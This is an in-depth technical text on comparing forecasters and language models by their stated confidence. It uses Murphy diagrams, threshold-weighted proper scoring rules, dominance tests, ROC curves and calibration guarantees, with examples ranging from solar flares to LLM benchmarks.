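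When comparing two models, it is easy to forget to check the thresholds just below each stated confidence. Suppose 70% of the answers are right, and one model always states 80% while the other always states 60%. Deployers with thresholds from 0.6 up to, but not including, 0.8 use the first model's answers but not the second's, so the first model's average loss minus the second's is c − 0.7, where c is the threshold. At 0.6 the first model is ahead by 0.10. Just below 0.8 it is behind by almost 0.10. At exactly 0.8 nobody uses either model's answers, so the difference is zero. Someone who checked only 0.6 and 0.8 would therefore wrongly conclude that the first model dominates.

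Ties between confidence and threshold are common with language models, because both tend to be round numbers. If a model states 95% for many answers, the clinic's loss may depend on whether the clinic uses answers at exactly 95%. So far, an answer exactly at the threshold has counted as unused. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead give it a fixed loss, equal to c(1−c) on the scale used here, whether it is right or wrong. The treatment of ties never affects the area under the curve, but it can affect the height at the one threshold a deployer cares about. Loveday and colleagues avoided ties with their thunderstorm forecasts, which are whole percentages. A forecast of 30% belongs to the highest category, so they placed that category's threshold at 29.5%.

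The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, so a model's average Brier score is twice the area under its curve. If the horizontal axis shows the log-odds of the threshold, ln(c/(1−c)), the area under the curve is the log loss. That axis also gives more room to thresholds like the clinic's, which are otherwise close to the edge of the plot.

Ehm and colleagues trace plots like the Murphy diagram back to Thompson and Brier in 1955 and to a 1977 paper by Allan Murphy. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri proposed the same plot for machine-learning classifiers and called it a Brier curve. Decision curves plot net benefit instead, but they rank models in the same order as Murphy diagrams at each threshold.

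### What a lower curve guarantees

By the mixture theorem, a model's average score under any proper rule is

∫ R(c)·w(c) dc, from c = 0 to 1,

with sums in place of the integral wherever the rule has point masses. Suppose the first model's curve, R₁, is nowhere higher than the second's, R₂. Since w is never negative, the integral of (R₁ − R₂)·w can't be positive, and the first model is no worse under any proper rule.

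If R₁ is also lower at some threshold, it is lower over a short interval starting there, because the curves jump only on reaching a stated confidence and continue in a straight line from there. Strictly proper rules give some weight to every interval, so the first model is then better under all of them, unless both models' scores are infinite.

The converse also holds. The elementary threshold score at c is itself a proper rule, so a model that is no worse than another under every proper rule has a curve that is nowhere higher. Krüger and Ziegel state the same equivalence for forecasts of averages in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018).

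Every threshold still needs to be checked even if only strictly proper rules are considered. If R₁ is higher than R₂ at some threshold, it is higher over a short interval. A rule with nearly all its weight on that interval, and a little spread over the rest, is strictly proper and ranks the second model as better. So whenever two curves cross, some strictly proper rules rank the models in opposite orders.

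Dominance also applies to deployers with more than two options, such as those who can have an answer checked, because their loss is a weighted sum of elementary threshold scores.

### Two calibrated models that serve different deployers

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and two calibrated models assign a confidence to each answer. Model A assigns 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model B assigns 100% to 20 answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other 80, of which 40 are right.

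Model A has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.20) and the better log loss (0.468 against 0.555). It even has the better Behavioral Alignment Score (0.360 against 0.323, where higher is better), although that score gives the clinic 18 times the brainstormer's weight. The curves are:

| Thresholds | Model A | Model B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.40c | 0.40c | equal |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.15 − 0.10c | 0.40c | Model A |
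| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.15 − 0.10c | 0.40(1−c) | Model A up to 5/6, then Model B |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.60(1−c) | 0.40(1−c) | Model B |

For the three deployers this gives:

| Deployer | c | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstormer | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Analyst | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Clinic | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Model B is better for every threshold between 5/6 and 1. The clinic can't use any of Model A's answers, because even the best group is right only 90% of the time, but it can use 20 of Model B's. If reviewing an answer takes one minute, Model B saves the clinic 20 minutes per hundred answers.

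Only a very lopsided scoring rule puts Model B ahead. Model A still scores better under the rule with weight 6c², but Model B does under the Beta rule with a = 19 and b = 1, whose average threshold equals the clinic's.

A model that always stated 60%, the overall success rate, provides a useful reference curve. Its curve would be 0.40c up to c = 0.6 and 0.60(1−c) after that. Models A and B both dominate this reference. Where a model's curve is above it, deployers with those thresholds would do better to ignore the model's confidences and act on the success rate alone.

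### Solar flares and ten forecasters

In the solar-flare comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the forecast from the US agency NOAA dominates ASSA, the Korean one. Over the 577 days compared, no user at any threshold would have done better with ASSA. NOAA also has a better Brier score (0.144 against 0.172) and log loss (0.449 against 0.515) than SIDC, a Belgian forecast, but it doesn't quite dominate SIDC, because its curve is lower at nearly every threshold rather than at all of them.

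The Brier score and log loss ranked ASSA and MCSTAT in opposite orders, and the two forecasts' curves cross. MCSTAT's curve is lower up to a threshold of about 0.30, and ASSA's is lower above 0.50. If both were recalibrated on the same data, MCSTAT would also have the better Brier score (about 0.16 against 0.18), so some users who did better with ASSA might prefer a recalibrated MCSTAT.

Ehm and colleagues also drew curves for the ten forecasters and 21 events that Merkle and Steyvers had used to compare scoring rules. They describe these data as artificial but modelled on a public forecasting survey. Only three of the 45 pairs show dominance: forecaster 3 dominates forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominates forecaster 10. The order of the other 42 pairs depends on the scoring rule, which helps explain why the rankings under log loss and the Brier score had so little in common. Forecaster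 3 has the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but forecasters 2, 5, 7 and 9 are each the single best choice for some users. Forecaster 9, for example, is best for users with thresholds from 0.02 to 0.04.

Ten overlapping curves are hard to read, so Ehm and colleagues added a strip that marks the best forecaster at each threshold. Users who know their threshold can choose from the strip. A developer who must release one model also needs the curves, because they show how much each group of deployers would lose from the choice. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which applies the method to forecasts of extreme financial losses, acknowledges that a decision maker can be left without an answer when curves cross. It suggests that the diagrams might eventually guide the choice of a scoring rule for such cases.

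### Refinement

For calibrated models, dominance depends only on how widely the confidences are spread. A deployer who used every answer would lose c times the share of wrong answers. Leaving an answer with confidence p below c avoids an expected loss of c(1−p) and adds one of (1−c)p, for a net saving of c − p. So

R(c) = c × (share of answers wrong) − average of max(c − p, 0).

The first term is the same for every model, and so is the average confidence, because it equals the success rate. One model therefore dominates another if its average of max(c − p, 0) is at least as large at every threshold and larger at some, which means that its confidences spread further towards 0 and 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues call such a forecast sharper and show that one calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when it is sharper.

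Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg described the same ordering in 1983 and called it refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could imitate the second forecaster using only the first one's forecasts and a random device. For example, someone could merge Model A's two groups to imitate a model that always states 60%.

Nobody could imitate Model B from Model A this way. Model B has a group in which every answer is right, but both of Model A's groups contain wrong answers, so any random mix of them would too. Nobody could imitate Model A from Model B either, because Model A has a group that is right only 30% of the time, and any random mix of Model B's groups is right at least half the time. Neither model is more refined than the other, so their curves have to cross.

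A calibrated forecast dominates a calibrated forecast that uses only part of its information. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate this with an event that depends on four independent pieces of information. Forecasts that correctly use one, two, three or all four pieces have successively lower curves. If two models each use information the other lacks, neither necessarily dominates.

In another of their examples, true probabilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1. One forecast is exact below ¼ and above ¾ but gives ½ for everything in between. The other is exact between ¼ and ¾ but gives ⅛ for lower probabilities and ⅞ for higher ones. The curves cross twice. The brainstormer and the clinic do better with the first forecast, and the analyst does better with the second. The second also has the better Brier score, because rounding adds 0.003 to its score and 0.010 to the first's.

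### ROC curves

A ROC curve plots the share of right answers that are used against the share of wrong answers that are used, as the confidence cutoff falls from 1 to 0. A higher curve is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross the same number of times as their Murphy curves. With calibration, both plots depend only on how the confidences are distributed. Murphy curves compare models at the same threshold, while ROC curves can compare them when the same number of answers is used from each.

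The ROC curves of Models A and B cross once. If each model passes only its 25 most confident answers, breaking ties at random, both average 22.5 correct answers. Model B gets more right when fewer than 25 answers pass, and Model A does when more than 25 pass. The clinic would prefer Model B, even though Model A has the larger area under the ROC curve (0.81, compared with 0.67 for Model B).

The correspondence doesn't hold when forecasts aren't calibrated, because the ROC curve depends only on how they rank the cases. Loveday and colleagues simulated events with true probabilities between 0 and 50% and compared four forecasts. The first was the true probability, the second was half of it, the third was double, and the fourth was the true probability with random noise added. The first three rank the cases identically, so they share a ROC curve, but their Brier scores are 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125.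 The noisy forecast ranks the cases worse than the others and has a Brier score of 0.108. Users with thresholds near 20% would still do better with it than with the halved or doubled probabilities.

Recalibration can lower a Murphy curve but not raise it on the data used to recalibrate. Once the stated confidence for each group of answers equals the share that are right, every deployer makes the choice with the lower average loss for that group. On new questions the shares may differ, so recalibration could raise the curve at some thresholds.

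### How much a sample can show

At any threshold c, the comparison between two models depends only on the answers where one model's confidence is above c and the other's isn't. For Models A and B at thresholds from 0.9 up, those are the 20 answers to which Model B assigns full confidence. At the clinic's threshold, each right answer among them adds 0.05 to Model B's lead, while a wrong one would subtract 0.95. A single wrong answer would therefore have cancelled the lead from the other 19.

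Twenty right answers in a row are weak evidence that a system is almost always right. At the usual 5% level, they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. It would take 59 in a row to show that the rate is above 95%, and 299 to show that it is above 99%. Among the 2,702 land-record pages that passed the Bangladeshi system's check, the error rate was 0.7%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 1.1%. Because that interval extends above 1%, even this sample doesn't quite show that a deployer with a threshold of 0.99 should rely on the check.

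The usual error bands can hide the problem. Ehm and colleagues draw 95% bands around the difference between two curves, using a standard test that assumes the average difference is roughly normally distributed. By this method, Model B's lead of 0.010 for the clinic has a standard error of only 0.002, which looks like very strong evidence.

Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use the bootstrap. They redraw the cases at random, with replacement, many times and recompute the curves each time. The bootstrap would also show a clear lead for Model B over Model A, because redrawing 20 right answers never produces a wrong one. Neither kind of band is reliable at a threshold where the most serious mistake hasn't appeared in the sample.

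Where there are enough cases, a band around the difference between the curves is more informative than a separate band around each, because separate bands can overlap even when one model is reliably better. When both models score the same answers, unusual questions tend to move both curves together, and taking the difference for each answer removes much of this shared variation.

Loveday and colleagues used paired bands to compare edited and automated thunderstorm forecasts. Besides the improvement at thresholds from 30% to 53% described earlier, the bands showed a clear improvement at 9.5%. They showed no clear improvement at 29.5%, although the forecasters paid particular attention to that threshold. Before calculating the bands, Loveday and colleagues averaged the differences over the whole region, since neighbouring places often have the same weather. A similar precaution makes sense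 for language models when several questions come from the same document.

These bands are pointwise, so each has a 95% chance of covering the true difference at its own threshold, but the chance that they all do is lower. With ten independent thresholds, at least one band would miss the true difference about 40% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the actual rate is lower, but someone who searches the whole diagram for a significant crossing will still find a false one more than 5% of the time.

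Confirming dominance is hard because the confidence bands for the difference between the curves would have to exclude zero in the same direction at every threshold, and two curves are usually close together near the ends of the scale. In a comparison of recession forecasts over 186 quarters, Ehm and colleagues found that a survey of professional forecasters had a lower curve than a simple statistical model at every threshold, but the bands excluded zero only at low thresholds.

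### Testing all thresholds together

Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, propose a single test for the whole diagram. It tests the hypothesis that the first model dominates the second, or at least is never worse.

1. For each case, compute the first model's elementary threshold score minus the second's, at every threshold.
2. Average these differences over the cases, and measure the area where the average is above zero. This is evidence against the hypothesis.
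3. For each case, toss a fair coin and reverse the sign of its difference at all thresholds if the coin lands heads. Then recompute the area.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the area is at least as large as the original one.

If the models are equally good, swapping their labels on any case should make no systematic difference, so the coin tosses show how large an area can arise by chance. Ehm and Krüger also use a version that squares the difference before summing it over thresholds.

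On the recession data, the test rejected the hypothesis that the statistical model dominates the survey, with p-values of 0.010 and 0.002 for the two versions. This is evidence that the survey is better at some thresholds. For the opposite hypothesis, that the survey dominates the model, both p-values were about 0.99. These are consistent with the survey being better at every threshold, but they don't prove it.

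The test can easily miss a crossing, as the example of Models A and B shows. Suppose Model B's 20 certain answers are all among the 50 that Model A puts at 90%. The area where Model A has the higher loss is 0.0017, but the coin tosses produce an average area of about 0.006. The test would therefore not reject the hypothesis that Model A dominates, even though Model B is better for the clinic in this sample. The area where Model B has the higher loss is 0.027, which is large enough to reject the reverse hypothesis. In both directions, most of the area that arises by chance comes from thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, where the possible differences are much larger than above 0.9.

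Someone who mainly cares about deployers like the clinic can run the test on a narrower range of thresholds, chosen before looking at the data. This removes noise from the middle of the scale, but the test still needs enough cases near the top. Using only a threshold of 0.95 would recreate the earlier problem, because a test based on coin tosses gives a seemingly decisive result from 20 differences in the same direction.

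The test requires few assumptions about how the data arose, but for hypotheses of dominance, its validity in large samples depends on an inequality that Ehm and Krüger conjecture but do not prove. In simulations of forecasts of a quantity, with 200 observations each, the test wrongly rejected true hypotheses at about the intended 5% rate or less. Ehm and Krüger provide R code for the test under the name fdtest. Another R package, murphydiagram, draws the curves, and Dimitriadis and colleagues also provide R code.

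### When the models give different answers

So far the models have rated the same answers. When each model gives its own answers, the one with the lower loss isn't necessarily more useful, so the diagram should plot usefulness instead, (1−c) × accuracy − R(c), where higher is better.

Suppose Model D gets 80 of the 100 questions right and always states 80%. Here it is beside Model A, which gets 60 right:

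| Threshold | Loss, Model A | Loss, Model D | Usefulness, Model A | Usefulness, Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 0.85 | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The loss curves cross at a threshold of 0.5, but the usefulness curves cross at 0.7. Deployers with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7 would choose Model A if they compared losses, although Model D is more useful to them. At a threshold of 0.95, the clinic can't use any answer from either model. Model A still has the lower loss there, but only because it gets fewer questions right and so has fewer right answers that go unused.

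The dominance theorem also holds for usefulness. If one model's usefulness is at least as high as another's at every threshold, it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule with the exact bonus for right answers described earlier, as long as that bonus is finite. Near a threshold of 0, usefulness equals the share of answers that are right and have a confidence above 0%, which is usually the model's accuracy. A less accurate model therefore can't dominate a more accurate one unless the more accurate model gives some of its right answers a confidence of 0%.

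### Curves for language models

The papers that developed Murphy diagrams applied them to weather, solar flares, the economy and social surveys. Wu and colleagues' study of behaviourally calibrated training includes a similar plot for language models, which shows the shares of right and wrong answers used at each threshold. Those shares and the model's accuracy are enough to compute both its Murphy curve and its usefulness. In a 2026 experiment that varied the penalty for wrong answers, Kalai and colleagues also measured usefulness at a few thresholds, but they used a different scale and told the models the penalty in advance.

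Part of a curve for a recent model follows from the 87 geometry problems discussed at the start, of which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine. Up to a threshold of 0.5, a deployer who trusts the stated confidences pursues every problem, so the curve is (78/87)c. Pursuing none of them gives (9/87)(1−c), which is lower for every threshold above 0.103:

| Threshold | Trusting the stated confidence | Pursuing none |
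|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| just below 0.50 | 0.448 | 0.052 |
| just below 0.75 | 0.126 | 0.026 |

At this last threshold, the deployer pursues only the 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or more. The resulting loss is much smaller than the loss from pursuing all 87, but still nearly five times the loss from pursuing none.

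## Which deployers does no threshold weighting represent?

Murphy diagrams and threshold weightings all describe each deployer by one number, the decision threshold. But deployers with the same threshold can need different things from a model. They may ask different questions, correct the model's confidence before using it, be able to use only a few answers, or have to choose among several answers.

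### Deployers who ask different questions

An average score pools all the test questions, so using it for brainstormers, analysts and clinics alike assumes that they ask the same mix of questions. Flores and colleagues state a related assumption in their analysis, that the share of positive cases stays the same between training and deployment.

Suppose a test has ten hard questions, which only clinics ask, and ten easy ones, which only analysts ask. Two models give the same answers but state different confidences for some of them:

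| Answers | Number right | Model E states | Model F states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hard | 4 | 96% | 80% |
| 5 hard | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 easy | 4 | 80% | 96% |
| 5 easy | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Over the whole test, each model assigns 96% confidence to five answers and 80% to another five, with four right in each group. Both models assign the same confidences to the other ten answers. Their Murphy curves are therefore identical, and every scoring rule gives them the same score.

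On the hard questions, though, the clinic uses the five answers that Model E puts at 96%, and one of them is wrong. The clinic's average elementary threshold score is 0.105 with Model E and 0.030 with Model F, which gives it no answers to use. The analyst uses all ten easy answers from either model and loses 0.05. Model F is better for the clinic and no worse for the analyst, but no weighting of thresholds can show this, because the weights multiply the same curve for both models.

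A developer who knows who asks which questions can give each type of question its own threshold weighting, for example concentrated near 0.95 for hard questions and near 0.5 for easy ones. The total score is still proper as long as the developer sorts the questions without looking at the model's confidence or the result, because the rule for each question is proper. For evaluation, it is simpler to draw a separate Murphy curve for each deployer's questions. Each curve is then based on fewer answers, which is a serious drawback at high thresholds.

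### Deployers who correct the confidence first

The mixture theorem assumes that a deployer uses an answer when the stated confidence exceeds c. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, treat this as one of several "threshold choice methods", which are ways of getting from a deployer's costs to a cutoff. They compare two classifiers on the same data: a naive Bayes model, which combines clues as if they were independent, and a decision tree. These are the expected losses when thresholds are evenly spread (lower is better):

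| How deployers set the cutoff | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Measure that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at one half | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| At c, taking confidence at face value | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| So that a share c of cases stays unused | 0.188 | 0.248 | Area under the ROC curve |

Naive Bayes gives such poor probabilities that stating 50% every time would have had a better Brier score (0.25). But it ranks the cases better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.791 against 0.671. The last method in the table uses only the ranking, so the analyst takes the top half of the cases and the clinic takes the top 5%. With that method, naive Bayes has the lowest loss in the table.

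This crude method leads to a loss of 0.083 even with a perfect ranking if half the cases are right, partly because the clinic leaves nine-tenths of the right ones unused. A deployer with enough past results can instead pick the cutoff that would have lost the least. Flores and colleagues note that this amounts to recalibrating the model. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that the expected loss is then the refinement loss, the part of the Brier score that recalibration can't remove.

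Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average of any proper score in a similar way:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, so it is the same for all models that rate the same answers. Discrimination measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Miscalibration and discrimination both affect a deployer who takes confidence at face value, but only discrimination affects one who recalibrates perfectly. A developer who expects deployers to recalibrate should therefore compare models after recalibration. The threshold weights still matter in that comparison, because the Murphy curves of two calibrated models can cross.

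This comparison favours models that need correcting, so it is fair only if deployers can correct them. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri consider it too optimistic to assume that users will choose the best cutoff, since users may not know how to find it and the best cutoff on old data may not be best on new data.

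### Deployers with a budget

A laboratory that can test five of a model's suggestions each week will test the five with the highest confidence. Its cutoff might be 90% one week and 40% the next, depending on that week's suggestions, so no fixed threshold c describes it. Errors in confidence affect this laboratory only when they change which suggestions it tests. If the model states 96% and 94% for suggestions whose true chances are 80% and 60%, the order is correct and the laboratory loses nothing. If an error makes it test the worse of two suggestions, its expected loss is the difference between their true chances, however small the error.

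When the budget K is known, a developer can simply count the right answers among the K most confident. When K varies, Flores and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Researchers also use this area to average over deployers who decide about each answer separately, which is the use that Hand criticizes. Flach and colleagues summarise the argument, which in the terms used here runs as follows:

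1. The area averages a model's performance over all cutoffs.
2. If deployers choose the best cutoff for their costs, each cutoff belongs to one threshold c, which is the share of answers at that confidence that are right.
3. The average gives each cutoff a weight proportional to the number of answers the model places there. The weight on each threshold therefore depends on the model's own confidences.

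For a calibrated model, with π the share of answers that are right, this gives

area = 1 − (average of R(p) over the model's own confidences p) / (2π(1−π)).

The two calibrated models from the previous section show the problem. Model A states 90% and 30% equally often, so its area averages the losses of deployers with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.3. Model B states 100% for a fifth of the answers and 50% for the rest, so its area averages over thresholds of 1 and 0.5. These are the average losses of both models for each set of deployers:

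| Thresholds taken from | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's confidences | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Model B's confidences | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The areas of 0.81 for Model A and 0.67 for Model B come from values of 0.09 and 0.16, which are based on different sets of deployers. Model B is better for the deployers on whom Model A's area is based. Hand compares using different sets to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres.

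Flach and colleagues reply that the trouble comes from assuming that deployers use the best cutoffs. They spread the thresholds evenly and set each cutoff at the confidence of a randomly chosen answer, whatever the deployer's costs. The expected loss is then a linear function of the area under the ROC curve, with the same weights for every model. But these would be strange deployers, since a clinic would be as likely as a brainstormer to use nearly every answer. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even a perfect ranking would give an average loss of 0.25.

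The rule that leaves a share c unused is a better reply, because it links the cutoff to the deployer's costs and its expected loss is also linear in the area. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that people misread Hand when they conclude that the area is flawed for every purpose. The objection doesn't affect the area's use as a measure of ranking, which is what the laboratory needs. A fixed threshold weight, such as the H-measure's, is still better for a clinic that judges each answer by its own costs.

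### Decisions among several answers

A deployer with three actions still fits the framework if the only uncertainty is whether one answer is right. The framework fails when the decision depends on which of several answers is right. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, give an example with three outcomes and two actions, which can stand for three diseases and two treatments. The benefits are:

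| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment H | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Treatment L | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Treatment L is better when 2p₁ > 3p₂ + 5p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of diseases 1, 2 and 3. If disease 3 is impossible, L is better once p₁ exceeds 60%, but if disease 2 is impossible, p₁ has to exceed about 71%. Either treatment can therefore be better when p₁ is two-thirds, depending on how the remaining third is divided between diseases 2 and 3.

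Checking each disease separately is also not enough. In the example, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for each disease on its own. But in a ninth of cases they give disease 1 a probability of two-thirds and disease 2 one-third, and the patient always has disease 2. The doctor chooses L in these cases and gets a benefit of 3 instead of 6. Following the forecasts yields an average benefit of 4.33 per patient, compared with 4.67 from giving everyone H. Yet the Brier score for several outcomes, which adds up the squared errors for each disease, is better for these forecasts (0.44) than for a forecast of one-third for each disease (0.67). Kleinberg and colleagues show that no bounded rule that scores the diseases separately and adds the results would detect the doctor's loss.

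Savage's form works for any finite number of outcomes, and a weighted sum of deployers' losses is still proper with more than two. With two outcomes, a single number c identifies each elementary deployer, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more, no family of basic rules described by a fixed number of parameters can generate every bounded proper rule, given mild smoothness conditions. A developer therefore can't draw a curve like Murphy's that covers every possible deployer.

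A developer can still list the decisions that matter and add up their losses, or consider only whether to use the model's top answer. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a deployer who loses 1 from a wrong answer, β from "I don't know" and nothing from a right answer. This deployer uses the top answer when its confidence is above 1−β, so calibrating that one number is enough. A deployer who considers missing a cancer worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one needs more than that.

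### Why next-word log loss doesn't grade confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, using log loss. The loss scores predictions of which word comes next, not of whether the model's answer is right.

Suppose 100 texts answer the same question. Sixty repeat a popular mistake, 25 give the right answer in one wording and 15 give it in another. Adding the losses for the individual words gives the log loss for the whole answer, which is lowest on average when the model assigns 60%, 25% and 15%. For a text with the second right wording, the loss splits into two parts:

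−ln 0.15 = −ln 0.40 − ln(0.15/0.40), or 1.90 = 0.92 + 0.98.

The first part is the log loss for predicting that the text gives a right answer, and the second is the log loss for predicting the text's wording. Neither part scores the model's own answer. The model's most likely answer is the popular mistake, which has a probability of 60%. That answer is never right, so a confidence trained on whether it is right would fall to zero.

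A model can lower its next-word loss just by predicting wording better. The threshold weight 1/(c(1−c)) shows whose decisions log loss favours only if the loss scores whether an answer is right. Developers have to grade answers to make that possible, as in the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier.

### When the model decides whether to answer

A threshold matters only if someone applies it. In many products the model itself decides whether to answer or decline, and its decision may not follow from its stated confidence.

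*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models from 2025. Each model was told that a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. The matching threshold, λ/(1+λ), rises from 9% to 99% as λ goes from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard, expert-level), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

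Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models declined or how confident they said they were. An explicit instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to the stated confidences themselves. They divided the points by 1+λ, which gives the same measure of usefulness as before. These are results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, which correspond to thresholds of at least 91%:

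| Model | Decisions consistent with stated confidence | Usefulness, model decides | Usefulness, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Applying the threshold helped all ten models, but their usefulness stayed below zero, so deployers this strict would have done better to use no answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often detect that they might be wrong but don't act on it. On this test, the stated confidences were often low enough to justify declining, but selecting answers by confidence didn't make them safe enough for a clinic. The confidences were more useful on GPQA Diamond, where the models made fewer mistakes. Averaged over all penalties, applying the threshold raised usefulness by 0.02 to 0.16,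 and nine of the ten models ended up above zero.

The ten models barely responded to penalties, whereas the stronger models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 usually did respond. But in both studies, the models' own choices served strict deployers badly. A deployer can avoid relying on those choices by having a separate program compare the model's stated confidence with the threshold.

### Guarantees for every deployer at once

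A developer who can't find out who the deployers are may prefer a guarantee for all of them to a good average, but a proper scoring rule doesn't provide that guarantee. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of all cases are positive, and a forecaster who only ever states 0% or 100% is correct in 80% of them. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. Relative to that baseline, the forecasts lower the analyst's average loss from 0.25 to 0.10, but they raise the brainstormer's from 0.05 to 0.10 and the clinic's from 0.025 to 0.10. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because for every bounded proper rule, there are forecasts that score as well as always stating the overall rate but leave some deployer clearly worse off.

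Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, lets every deployer who chooses among at most K actions calculate their true average loss from the stated probabilities. It also guarantees that the deployer couldn't lower that loss by following the decision rule suited to someone else's costs. For right-or-wrong answers and two actions, decision calibration at every threshold is the same as ordinary calibration, because two nearby thresholds isolate the answers whose stated probabilities fall between them.

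Decision calibration can need much less data than full calibration when there are many outcomes. Full calibration requires checking every combination of probabilities a model might output. If the model rounds to the nearest 10%, there are 11 combinations for two outcomes, 8,008 for seven and about 20 million for twenty. The data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. For decision calibration, it grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and actions, because the method checks average errors over large groups of predictions that lead to the same action.

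The recalibration method finds the division into regions with the worst errors, corrects the average error in each region and repeats. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a classifier for seven skin conditions, with 500 randomly generated sets of costs and three actions. After about five rounds, the losses deployers would have calculated were much closer to the real ones, but the real losses fell only slightly. The benefit was smaller with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The search for the worst division is also hard, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximate search. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although it needs only a modest amount of data.

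U-calibration gives a weaker guarantee, but one that holds for any number of actions. It limits how much any deployer with bounded payoffs can lose by following the forecasts instead of acting on the overall success rate, which is known only afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues define the error as the largest total shortfall, over all forecasts, that any such deployer could have. For right-or-wrong outcomes, they show that elementary threshold scores are enough to estimate this error to within a factor of two. In a Murphy diagram, this means finding the threshold where the model's curve is furthest above the curve of a model that always states the overall success rate.

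Their forecasting method makes no assumptions about how outcomes arise, and its expected error over T forecasts grows in proportion to √T. The best method they cite for ordinary calibration guarantees only an error proportional to T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, these rates give errors of 0.01 and 0.046 per forecast after 10,000 forecasts. For K possible outcomes, they prove a bound of K√T for any deployer chosen in advance. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (2024) improves this to √(KT), the best possible rate.

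U-calibration needs less data partly because it only compares forecasts with the overall success rate. Suppose every answer in the first half of a sequence is right and every answer in the second half is wrong. A forecaster who states the success rate so far says 100% throughout the first half and then drifts down to 50%. In a long sequence, every deployer does about as well as with a constant 50%, so the U-calibration error per forecast is close to zero. Yet every forecast in the second half is at least 50 points too high, and a deployer could have done better by not using answers whenever the forecast was below 100%. Kleinberg and colleagues show that only ordinary calibration rules out such missed improvements for every deployer.

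A model that always states its overall success rate as its confidence satisfies both guarantees perfectly, but it can harm deployers whose questions differ from the average. That rate is 75% for the 20 hard and easy questions above. A deployer with a threshold of 0.70 who asked only the hard questions would use all ten answers and lose an average of 0.28 per question, compared with 0.18 if they used none. Zhao and colleagues point to multicalibration for decisions that depend on the question as well as the confidence. Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups of questions at once, so it could protect this deployer if the hard questions were one of the groups.
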